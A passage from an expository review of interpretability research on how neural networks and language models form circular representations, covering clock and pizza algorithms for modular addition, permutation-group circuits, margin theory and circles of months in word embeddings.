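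For the four frequencies, the weighted sums differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent of its average size. Yip and colleagues also wanted a guaranteed limit on the error that they could derive from the weights without running the network on every pair. The bounds they got this way were much looser, between 48 and 70 percent. These bounds are still informative, since estimating every integral as zero would be 100 percent off, but the gap between them and the measured errors suggests that the explanation misses some of what makes the sum so accurate. The researchers say they don't fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

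Many of their other networks, but not all, showed the same pattern. Of the 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all relevant units. Of those 100, 78 followed the double-phase rule closely at every main frequency, and 54 had roughly even phases. The measured errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the individual circles in those 100 networks.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports an experiment that supports the idea that the absolute value is what lets the network add. A ReLU unit computes x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the phases are evenly spread. In the experiment, a ReLU network was trained on addition modulo 23, and its units also followed the double-phase rule. The ReLU was then replaced with other functions without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, which keep the sign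 of their input, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, the same as guessing among 23 answers.

The phases don't have to be evenly spaced if there are enough units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for networks that give each unit two random phases, one for a and one for b, and use their sum as the output phase. The probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built networks of this kind for addition modulo 97. With cosine weights and ReLU units, average accuracy was 37 percent with 64 units, 75 percent with 128 and 98 percent with 256. With x² instead of ReLU, 64 units were enough for 96 percent, so ReLU can replace squaring but needs more units. Using separate phases for a and b also averages out the dependence on a − b, so opposite points are no longer a special problem.

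The input weights of Swaroop's trained networks unexpectedly looked more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low level, than like cosines. Such a weight encodes little more than which half of the circle a number is on. The phases still followed the sum rule, even in networks that had failed to learn addition because 30 percent of their training labels were wrong. These networks got only 0.4 percent of unseen sums right, but when Swaroop kept their frequencies and phases and replaced the weights with ideal waves (square for the inputs, cosine for the outputs), accuracy rose to 95.8 percent. The relation between the phases therefore seems to matter more than the exact shape of the waves.

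### Why a pizza can have clock-like logits

The integral account also explains why the clock formula fits the logits of Yip and colleagues' pizza network better than the pizza formula does. When they counted only the contribution from the |x|/2 part of the ReLU units, the pizza formula fit better, explaining 99 percent of the variation compared with 85 percent for the clock formula.

The difference arises because most units also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This response contributes a term with the same form as an accompanying pizza's. The term favours the right answer most strongly where the main term is weakest, so the total depends much less on a − b and looks more like a clock. Zhong and colleagues' test with isolated circles would not show this, because keeping only one circle removes its partner at twice the frequency.

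This is compatible with their finding that the accompanying circles barely affect accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score, while the training loss also falls as the correct answer's lead widens. A network can thus use the pizza algorithm's midpoint in its first steps and still produce nearly the same logits as the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and claim that networks of both types run the same algorithm.

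## When two descriptions fit the same network, which one is its algorithm?

The claim that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm rests on what enters their ReLU units. A unit's *pre-activation* is the weighted sum that goes into its ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume that every pre-activation in the first layer of ReLU units has the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where w is again 2πk/p, and φ and ψ are two phases that belong to the unit. This *simple-neuron model*, a cosine in a plus a cosine in b, comes from McCracken and colleagues. They fitted such cosines to the first layer of networks with and without attention. The fit was very close, and across a large part of the training settings they tried, the networks still got every sum right when the fitted cosines replaced the real units.

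### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at all the units with the same frequency together. Each pair (a, b) produces one pre-activation per unit, and this list of values is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. Their theorem gives the shape that the points form. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the angle-addition formula turns the pre-activation into

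cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

The two brackets are the same for every unit, and only the factors cos φ and sin φ differ from unit to unit. So even a hundred units carry only two numbers about the pair, twice the coordinates of its midpoint. The points for all pairs lie in a flat disc, the pizza.

If the phases are independent, the units carry the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Each pair of inputs then has one position on a circle for a and another on a circle for b. Together, these pairs of positions form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines flattens the torus into the disc.

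The clock's point, with coordinates cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), appears in neither case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The algebra alone can't establish this, because the simple-neuron model excludes the clock by assumption. It adds a cosine in a to a cosine in b, and that sum never contains a product of the two. Whether ordinary attention multiplies its inputs has to be measured.

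For the most direct measurement, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as their examples of a clock and a pizza, and applied principal component analysis to the pre-activations for one frequency in each. In both networks, two components accounted for over 99 percent of the variance, and the plots showed nearly identical discs. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side (*concatenated*) instead of added together, four components accounted for about 25 percent each, as expected for a torus.

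If a unit's two phases differ by an angle Δ, the disc's two coordinates account for a share cos²(Δ/2) of the unit's variation. When the phases are independent, this share averages one half, and the variation splits equally among four components, with 25 percent each. A share of 99 percent means that the phases typically differ by no more than about 11 degrees, or two places on a circle of 59. The remaining 1 percent must also include any products that attention has formed.

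The researchers then checked hundreds of networks by recording which pair (a, b) makes each unit respond most strongly. If the phases are equal, this pair has a = b. The pairs clustered around a = b in both networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention. A statistic that is zero for identical distributions was 0.03 between these two types and 0.17 between ordinary attention and concatenation.

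They told these shapes apart by counting holes in networks with up to three layers of ReLU units. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a void. Networks with either type of attention mostly started with a disc and moved towards a circle in later layers, while networks with concatenated inputs went straight from a torus to a circle.

So the claim about the clock is well supported only for the pre-activations of the first ReLU layer. An appendix to the same paper reports that with ordinary attention a few first-layer units carry an additional term in a + b, and describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. McCracken and colleagues found such second-order terms more widely in the later layers of deeper transformers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used only the modulus 59, so their experiments don't include the modulo-113 network, where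 Nanda and colleagues had found two attention heads that multiply. The two attention types still differ on gradient symmetricity. The paper's text calls them very close, but its table labels this difference "very strong".

### From angles to remainders

McCracken and colleagues describe the same units using sets of numbers instead of angles. A *coset* is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given divisor of the modulus. Modulo 6, the cosets for the divisor 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The *Chinese Remainder Theorem* says that if the modulus is a product of factors that have no common factors with each other, the remainders on division by those factors determine the number.

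Take 55 + 46 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13:

- Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 6 and 4, so the answer leaves 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
- Divided by 13, they leave 3 and 7, so the answer leaves 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

Only 10 is in both lists, and 55 + 46 = 101 does leave 10 modulo 91.

Circles can carry out this procedure exactly. With k = 13, the number t sits at the angle 2πt/7, so the circle has only seven positions, each shared by the 13 numbers in one coset. With k = 7, the circle has 13 positions. A wrong answer can share the right answer's position on one of these circles but not on both. The angles hardly matter here, because any seven labels with the right addition table would work as well as seven points on a circle.

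Most of the moduli in this report are prime, however, and a prime modulus has no such cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce *approximate cosets*, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on one circle. Modulo 66 with k = 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 all sit at the same point, and a cosine unit responds to them equally. Modulo 67 with the same k, these 11 numbers sit at 11 consecutive places and form an approximate coset. A unit centred on 30 responds to 30 with strength 1 and to 0 and 60, at the ends of the run, with strength 0.89.

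The proposed algorithm, the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*, takes a few frequencies and intersects approximate cosets that contain the answer. Suppose the answer is 10 modulo 59, and take the numbers within three places of it on each of three circles:

| Circle | Numbers within three places of 10 |
|---|---|
| k = 3 | 9, 10, 11, 29, 30, 49, 50 |
| k = 17 | 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 48, 55 |
| k = 44 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 57 |

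Again only 10 appears in every row. The computation is nearly discrete when described this way, since it only involves set membership. But the sets in the table are narrower than those of a real unit. A cosine is positive on half of its circle, and if each set covers half a circle around 10, nine of the 59 numbers are in all three. To choose between the nine, the network needs either the strengths of the responses or many more units with different centres.

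The definition also permits runs of any length, and every sinusoidal function satisfies it, as noted in the proof that ReLU units respond only on approximate cosets. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the units are cosines. The logarithmic number of frequencies is not evidence for remainders over angles either, because the guarantee behind it is about sums of the clock's cosine scores.

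The most specific evidence comes from the composite modulus 66, where networks of every type tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But McCracken and colleagues also report that networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others, and that they found no meaningful difference between the units with exact cosets and the rest. One exact coset doesn't identify a number modulo 66, so these networks also needed the blurred sets from the other frequencies.

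### Permutations, where one circle is not enough

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. The order in which permutations are applied can matter. Take four cards in the order 1 2 3 4. Swapping the first and third cards gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1. Rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, so they can't represent all permutations. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅. The network receives two of them and has to pick the permutation that results from applying one after the other.

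In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that such networks generalize the clock with matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combination of a and b. For modular addition, 2 × 2 rotation matrices do this. S₅ has a "standard" representation with 4 × 4 matrices and a "sign" representation that assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

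In their algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotation matrices it equals 2 · cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's score times two.

Their main network for S₅ had one layer of 128 ReLU units. The sign and standard representations accounted for nearly all of its embeddings, and their two trace formulas explained 84.8 percent of the variation in its logits. The terms for the product, ρ(ab), made up only 11 percent of the variation in the units devoted to the standard representation, but deleting them raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that comes from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. Deleting the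 terms for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect. The researchers found the same signs of matrix multiplication in networks for seven groups, but they didn't work out how ReLU units multiply matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every unit's inputs take only a few distinct values, which depend on the coset each group element belongs to. In the group of permutations of five objects, for example, the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

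The permutation that acts first moves the object in place 5 to some place i, and the permutation that acts second moves the object in some place j to place 1. The combined permutation therefore moves 5 to 1 exactly when i = j. In the illustration by Stander and colleagues, a unit for this coset receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for i = 1 to 5 and the same values with opposite signs for j. The sum is 2(i − j), which is zero only when i = j. Because of the ReLU, this unit is active only when the sum is positive, and another unit with reversed signs is active when it is negative. Activity in either unit is evidence against every answer that moves 5 to 1. Whether the permutation moves 5 to 1 is one of 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting place and destination, which together identify the permutation.

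Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks trained on S₅. In 126 of them, removing every unit that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the units, because matching places no longer cancelled, but it did not fall when they reversed both signs. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one unit compute what would otherwise take two, lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account predicts neither the coset pattern nor this improvement.

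The trace formula fit the logits so well because counting shared cosets gives the same score. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. For ab followed by the inverse of c, this is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts shared cosets gets this score without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that the two kinds of score correlate.

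The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues extracted from the ReLU units don't show which description is the network's algorithm either. One can write a permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 where the row for an object's starting place crosses the column for its destination. The 25 entries of this table are the 25 coset facts, and a weighted sum of them gives any entry of the standard matrix. A network that records where each object goes therefore also records ρ(ab), regardless of how it computed the result.

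### An attempt to unify and verify the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a geometric structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The standard matrices of S₅ act on a four-dimensional space, where five evenly spaced points form the corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. Each matrix permutes these corners. For a given unit, one input moves one corner and the other input moves another. The unit receives the difference between the two corners' new positions along a fixed direction. The values from −4 to 4 in the example above are the positions of the five corners along that direction.

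This explains the coset pattern, because a unit's value depends only on where a corner lands. It also explains the matrix pattern, because a corner's new position is a linear function of the matrix. Wu and colleagues prove that a function of one input fits both earlier observations exactly when it has this form. Through its output weights, each unit lowers an answer's logit in proportion to how closely that answer would bring the unit's two corners together. The right answer avoids the largest reductions because the units whose corners it brings together are inactive.

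The account also explains why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest set of points that the standard matrices rearrange has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 units. The other representation needs ten points, and therefore 10² = 100 units.

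Wu and colleagues verify an explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a trained network faster than testing every input pair. The program builds an ideal version of the network that follows the explanation exactly, then measures the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest incorrect one. It also calculates how far the real logits can be from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this error, the real network must be right. Because the ideal network is symmetric, its margin is the same for every pair, so the program has to check only one.

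They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. The program guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, and on average it ran about three times as fast as trying all the pairs. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking units for some pairs of corners, and the researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. A program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

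That result doesn't refute the coset account, since the guarantee may have failed because the program's estimates were too conservative. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore weak evidence for the coset account.

### What makes two algorithms the same?

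McCracken and colleagues defend their unification by pointing out that a search algorithm stays the same however a program stores its list of places to visit. They also cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what problem a system solves, how it solves it and what physically carries out the solution. Oddly, they put the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the level of *what* problem the networks solve, but all networks that add correctly solve the same problem. To identify an algorithm, the account has to describe how the networks add, and whether they add in the same way depends on what one compares.

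If only *input-output behaviour* counts, the clock, the pizza and a memorized table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 are the same algorithm. Requiring equal logits as well as equal answers separates the ideal clock from the ideal pizza, but it doesn't reliably separate trained networks. Yip and colleagues' pizza, for example, had clock-like logits.

Comparing *intermediate variables* separates the two ideal algorithms, because only the pizza computes the midpoint. The same comparison groups the two kinds of trained network together, because almost everything that enters the first ReLU layer is a midpoint in both. The comparison has to specify the stage, though, since after the ReLU layer both kinds of network contain the sine and cosine of the sum. Similarly, for permutations, the coset and matrix explanations give the same description of what the units end up recording, but different descriptions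 of the step that produces it.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prefer *geometry up to projection*. In their view, all these networks approximate one map from a torus to a circle, and the disc is a flattened version of the torus. This criterion can't rule out the clock algorithm, which they say doesn't occur, because the clock formula is also a map from that torus to that circle. Flattening also loses information, since pairs of opposite numbers have different points on the torus but share a midpoint in the disc. A network using a single circle could therefore add these pairs correctly from the torus but not from the disc.

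The *error pattern*, meaning which sums a network gets wrong or nearly wrong when it can use fewer circles, takes such differences into account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that units in networks with ordinary attention also respond less as a and b move apart, so these networks share part of the pizza's weakness with opposite numbers. But when Zhong and colleagues reduced their two networks to single circles, the right answer's logit depended mainly on a − b in the pizza and varied with a + b in the clock. The right answer's logit is therefore low for different sums in the two networks, even though the same kind of disc enters the ReLU units of both.

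## Why do networks trained on discrete data form circles?

If a task's answers were just labels, with 3 no more related to 4 than to 50, a classifier would do best to place them all equally far apart. Three points can be equally far apart in a plane, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four need a third dimension, where they form a tetrahedron. In general, K equidistant points need K − 1 dimensions, and the shape they form is called a *simplex*.

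Trained classifiers often end up with this shape. When training continues long after a network gets its training examples right, the final-layer activations for each class draw together almost to a single point, and these points move to the corners of a simplex. The output weights for each class line up with its corner. This is *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two corners, measured from the centre of the simplex, is −1/(K − 1).

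For addition modulo 97, neural collapse would produce a simplex with 96 dimensions. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on this task and found that both the embeddings and the output weights lay on circles. They treat the solution as two-dimensional, which is an extreme case. Most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained had three to five main frequencies, so they used about six to ten dimensions, still far fewer than a simplex needs.

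### What a circle costs and saves

A network that arranges its answers in a circle separates them less than it could, so the circle must have another advantage. Tan and colleagues argue that this advantage is simplicity. They compare two tables of output weights, each with one unit vector per answer. The vectors point to the corners of a simplex in one table and to evenly spaced points on a circle in the other.

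The simplex has the lower training loss. With 97 answers and logits that range from −1 to 1, its advantage is about 0.236, and this gap approaches a constant as the number of answers grows. But the simplex also incurs a larger weight penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weight table's singular values (the strengths of the independent directions it breaks down into). This sum is 96.5 for the simplex and 13.9 for the circle. The circle has the lower total loss once the penalty coefficient exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003, and this threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

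This result depends largely on assuming that the table is the product of two layers, each with its own weight decay. In that case, the sum of strengths is the right penalty. Weight decay on a single table would penalize both shapes equally, because it adds up squared lengths and both tables consist of 97 vectors of length 1.

The comparison also favors the circle because the logits are small. By the same formulas, the simplex gives the right answer a probability of 2.8 percent and the circle gives it 2.2 percent, both far below a trained network's confidence. If all logits are ten times larger, these probabilities become 99.6 percent for the simplex and only 8 percent for the circle. The comparison doesn't account for the much longer vectors that a single circle needs to produce a confident prediction.

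Tan and colleagues also explain why the output weights organize before the embeddings do, an order that earlier studies of training had reported. Every training sum adjusts the output weights of all 97 answers, because the softmax gives each of them some probability, but it adjusts only the embeddings of the numbers it contains. Once the output weights lie in a plane, they restrict the embeddings too. For a final-layer activation, the gradient of the loss is proportional to

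W(q − y),

where the columns of W are the output vectors, q lists the network's probabilities, and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. This is a weighted sum of output vectors, so it lies in their plane. The loss can then move the embeddings only within a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. Within the plane, the proof goes on, even spacing gives the lowest loss, exactly for the output weights and approximately for the embeddings.

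The pizza algorithm reveals a gap in the argument about embeddings. The argument places the sum of two equally long embeddings at half the sum of their angles, but for about half of all pairs the sum points in the opposite direction. The model leaves out the ReLU units that correct for this. The argument also assumes the plane, so the explanation of why the output weights collapse into one depends on the cost comparison.

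### Waves from the largest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives circles without assuming a plane. A network's *margin* is the smallest amount, across all sums, by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. Larger weights can increase the margin, so a fair comparison fixes their total size. The margin is relevant to training with a weight penalty because Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalized loss approach the largest margin possible for the total size of their weights.

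The theorem for modular addition assumes the following:

- The modulus p is an odd prime, and the margin covers all p² sums.
- The network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units without constant terms. Each unit squares its input and adds (u_a + v_b)² · w_c to the logit of answer c, where u, v and w are its weights for the two inputs and the output.
- The size of the network is the cube root of the sum of its units' cubed lengths, where a unit's length is that of all its weights taken as one vector. Doubling a unit's weights multiplies its output by eight, so under this measure one large unit costs as much as several small ones that produce the same total.

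With size 1, the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). In any network that reaches it, each active unit has a single frequency k, and its weights are

u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + φ), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + ψ), w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ),

with a constant λ. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit. The input weights are those of the simple-neuron model, and the output phase is the sum of the input phases, as Swaroop found in trained networks.

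A unit keeps to one frequency because of how its weights combine. Squaring u_a + v_b produces the product 2u_a v_b, along with terms that depend on one input only and cancel on average. Over all sums, the unit's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

Σ û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k),

where k runs over the nonzero frequencies and û(k) is the strength and phase of frequency k in u. Each term multiplies three strengths, but the size limit applies to the sum of their squares. Suppose a unit divides its budget equally between two frequencies. Each strength falls to 0.71 of what it was, each product of three falls to 0.35, and the two products together reach only 0.71. A pure wave does better than any mixture.

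This maximizes the average lead, but the margin depends on the smallest one. When all frequencies contribute equally, the cosines add up to −½ for every wrong answer, so the smallest lead equals the average.

If each number is placed on all (p − 1)/2 circles at once, with equal radii, the circles together take up p − 1 dimensions. The cosine between any two different numbers is then −½ divided by (p − 1)/2, or −1/(p − 1), so the numbers lie at the corners of the simplex. A single circle is the simplex projected onto a plane, and a network with four circles has kept eight of the simplex's dimensions. On this view, the saving that Tan and colleagues calculate could limit how many circles a network keeps, although neither theorem predicts the three to five that networks tend to have.

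A network can get every sum right without using waves. Morwani and colleagues construct one from squaring units whose weights don't concentrate on any frequencies, but its margin is smaller. In their experiments, networks with squaring units and the matching penalty approached the predicted margin, used all frequencies, and had almost perfectly pure waves. The proof doesn't cover ReLU units, but a ReLU network trained modulo 71 with an ordinary penalty came close to pure waves, with around 90 percent of the power of a typical unit's weights at one frequency. Morwani and colleagues also prove a similar result for certain other mathematical groups.

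### Why months form a circle in text

Nobody trains a language model on a complete table of month arithmetic, yet its months lie on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to how often words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. The matrix

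M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative for pairs that do so less often.

Some simple language models, such as word2vec, learn one vector per word from these co-occurrences alone. The main directions of their embeddings are approximately the *eigenvectors* of M. Applying M to an eigenvector multiplies all its values by the same number, called its *eigenvalue*. Directions with large eigenvalues matter most, because the embedding scales each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

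Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Call the entry for an interval of d months C(d). Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is then the row above it, shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a matrix is *circulant*. To see what it does to a wave, give month m the value cos(30° · km) and multiply by the matrix. The months d places before and after m have the same weight, C(d), and their values add up to

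cos(30° · k(m − d)) + cos(30° · k(m + d)) = 2 · cos(30° · kd) · cos(30° · km).

The factor cos(30° · km) is the value we started with, and the rest doesn't depend on m. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the sine with the same k works in the same way. The eigenvalue for both is

C(0) + 2 · Σ C(d) · cos(30° · kd) + C(6) · cos(180° · k),

where d runs from 1 to 5. For a simple example, let C(0) = 1 and let C halve with every further month:

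| k | Degrees per month | Eigenvalue | Radius relative to the first circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The first two directions show the months in calendar order on a circle. On the second circle the months go round twice, so January coincides with July. If we plot the first circle with one direction of the second as a third axis, we get a saddle-shaped curve.

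Real text comes fairly close to perfect symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, analysed 17 million words of Wikipedia and found that the interval between months alone accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the month matrix. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues for each circle equal; they were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The median step between months was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second. "May" needed special treatment because it is usually a verb. Karkada and colleagues had the same problem with word embeddings, but in the language model Gemma 2 2B, "May" moved into its place on the circle when the prompt made clear that it was a month.

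### The circle without month pairs

The circle of months does not depend only on how often months occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months in the co-occurrence matrix to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance would produce, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers summarize this test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, although they edited the matrix instead of the text. Deleting the sentences would be a somewhat different intervention, since the months would then occur together far less often than chance and would also lose some of their other neighbours.

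The explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers treat the season t as a *latent variable*, a quantity that never appears in the data but influences what does. Each word has a favourite season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, how often they occur together depends only on the distance between their favourite seasons. The matrix for all seasonal words is then circulant too, and its largest eigenvalues grow with the number of such words. The test changed 144 entries out of 625 million, too few to disturb those directions much. January and February stay close because they keep similar company.

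After the month pairs were removed, as few as ten strongly seasonal words, together with the twelve months, were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how their vectors relate to the months' vectors, so some success was to be expected. But randomly chosen words also helped, though more slowly, which fits the idea that seasonal information is spread widely across the vocabulary.

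### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the argument from intervals on a circle to other symmetries. In music, they study the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a piece moves every chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion swaps major and minor chords while reversing their order. If these operations leave the chord co-occurrences unchanged, the theory predicts that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of equal radius in the same plane. The symmetry accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the chord matrix. In the leading plane, the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98, compared with 0.40 after shuffling the labels.

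Each semitone moves a chord by 150 degrees on these circles. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the result is the circle of fifths from music theory. The order on such a circle depends on which items occur together, and these may not be adjacent on a keyboard.

For stars, the shape is a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the embedding consists of *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Other researchers had found a sphere in Mistral Large 2's activations for 188 stars and constellations. Storan and colleagues showed that these activations also contain higher harmonics, as the theory predicts. They found a weaker version of the sphere in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words. They had chosen these from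 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them already followed position in the sky, so the result shows that suitable text exists but not how common it is. The proofs cover word embeddings but not large language models, where the match has only been observed.

### Circles from algebra and circles from text

Co-occurrence can't explain the circles in modular addition. In the complete addition table, every pair of inputs occurs exactly once, and each input occurs equally often with each answer, so the matrix M would be zero for all of these pairs. A word-embedding model would learn nothing from it. The pattern appears only in both inputs and the answer together, which is the relation the network has to compute.

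This difference affects which frequencies a network learns. In arithmetic modulo a prime, every frequency works equally well, and separate training runs produce different ones. In text, how often words occur together determines which circle is largest, and for months the largest circle places them in calendar order.

If a circle comes from the algebra of a task, there is some reason to expect the network to compute with it, because rotation produces the answers and the waves produce them with small weights. But later layers of the modulo-113 network appeared not to use the sixth circle in its embedding. A circle that comes from text statistics gives no reason to expect such computation, since word2vec places the months on a circle even though it has no later layers that could add anything to a month.

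A large language model could form a circle of months for both kinds of reason, since its training text also contains statements such as "five months after November is April". But we would expect the statistics of text to produce this circle even in a model that never calculates with months, so finding it is not evidence that the model does such calculations.

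## Do language models calculate with their circles of days and months?

A language model can have circles of days and months and still be unable to calculate with them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century laid out in circles inside GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every interval up to a full cycle. GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, while two larger models did much better:

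| Model | Weekdays right (of 49) | Months right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also have the circles and might calculate with them, but their scores alone don't show whether they do. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were exactly one month too early. A rotation that stops short would produce such errors, but so would an ordinary sum that is off by one. Both models also failed at the same sums in explicit form, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so they have no general skill at modular addition to apply to the calendar.

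### When a circle counts as one feature

A circle needs two coordinates, so one could regard it as two ordinary features that someone has plotted together. Engels and colleagues propose a definition that separates the two cases. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
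- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A feature that can't be split in either way is *irreducible*. The coordinates of a circle are not independent, because knowing the cosine of an angle leaves at most two possible values for the sine. Both coordinates can also be nonzero at the same time.

The days of the week fail the second condition if it is taken literally. A line through any two of seven exact points misses the other five, which is enough to make the set a mixture of a lower-dimensional part and a remainder. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. They compute how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where it gives the least, and what share of the points lies in a narrow band around a line.

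The researchers used *sparse autoencoders* to find candidates without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Two directions are enough to span a circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point, and the training penalizes that. So the dictionary tends to end up with many similar directions spread around the circle, and grouping them should recover the circle.

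The researchers found the three circles by sorting about 25,000 directions from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and inspecting roughly half of them by eye. They then ranked the 1,000 groups on a score that combines the two measures, and weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. In Mistral 7B they looked through about 2,000 groups and again found weekdays and months, but no other clear example. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

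### Swapping one day for another

To test whether the models use their circles, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation at the token for the starting day. They fitted a circle to the activations at that token, then moved the activation for a prompt about Monday to the point for another day, such as Thursday. They replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that nothing else at that token could indicate Monday. If later layers get the day from the circle, the model should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with Saturday instead of Wednesday.

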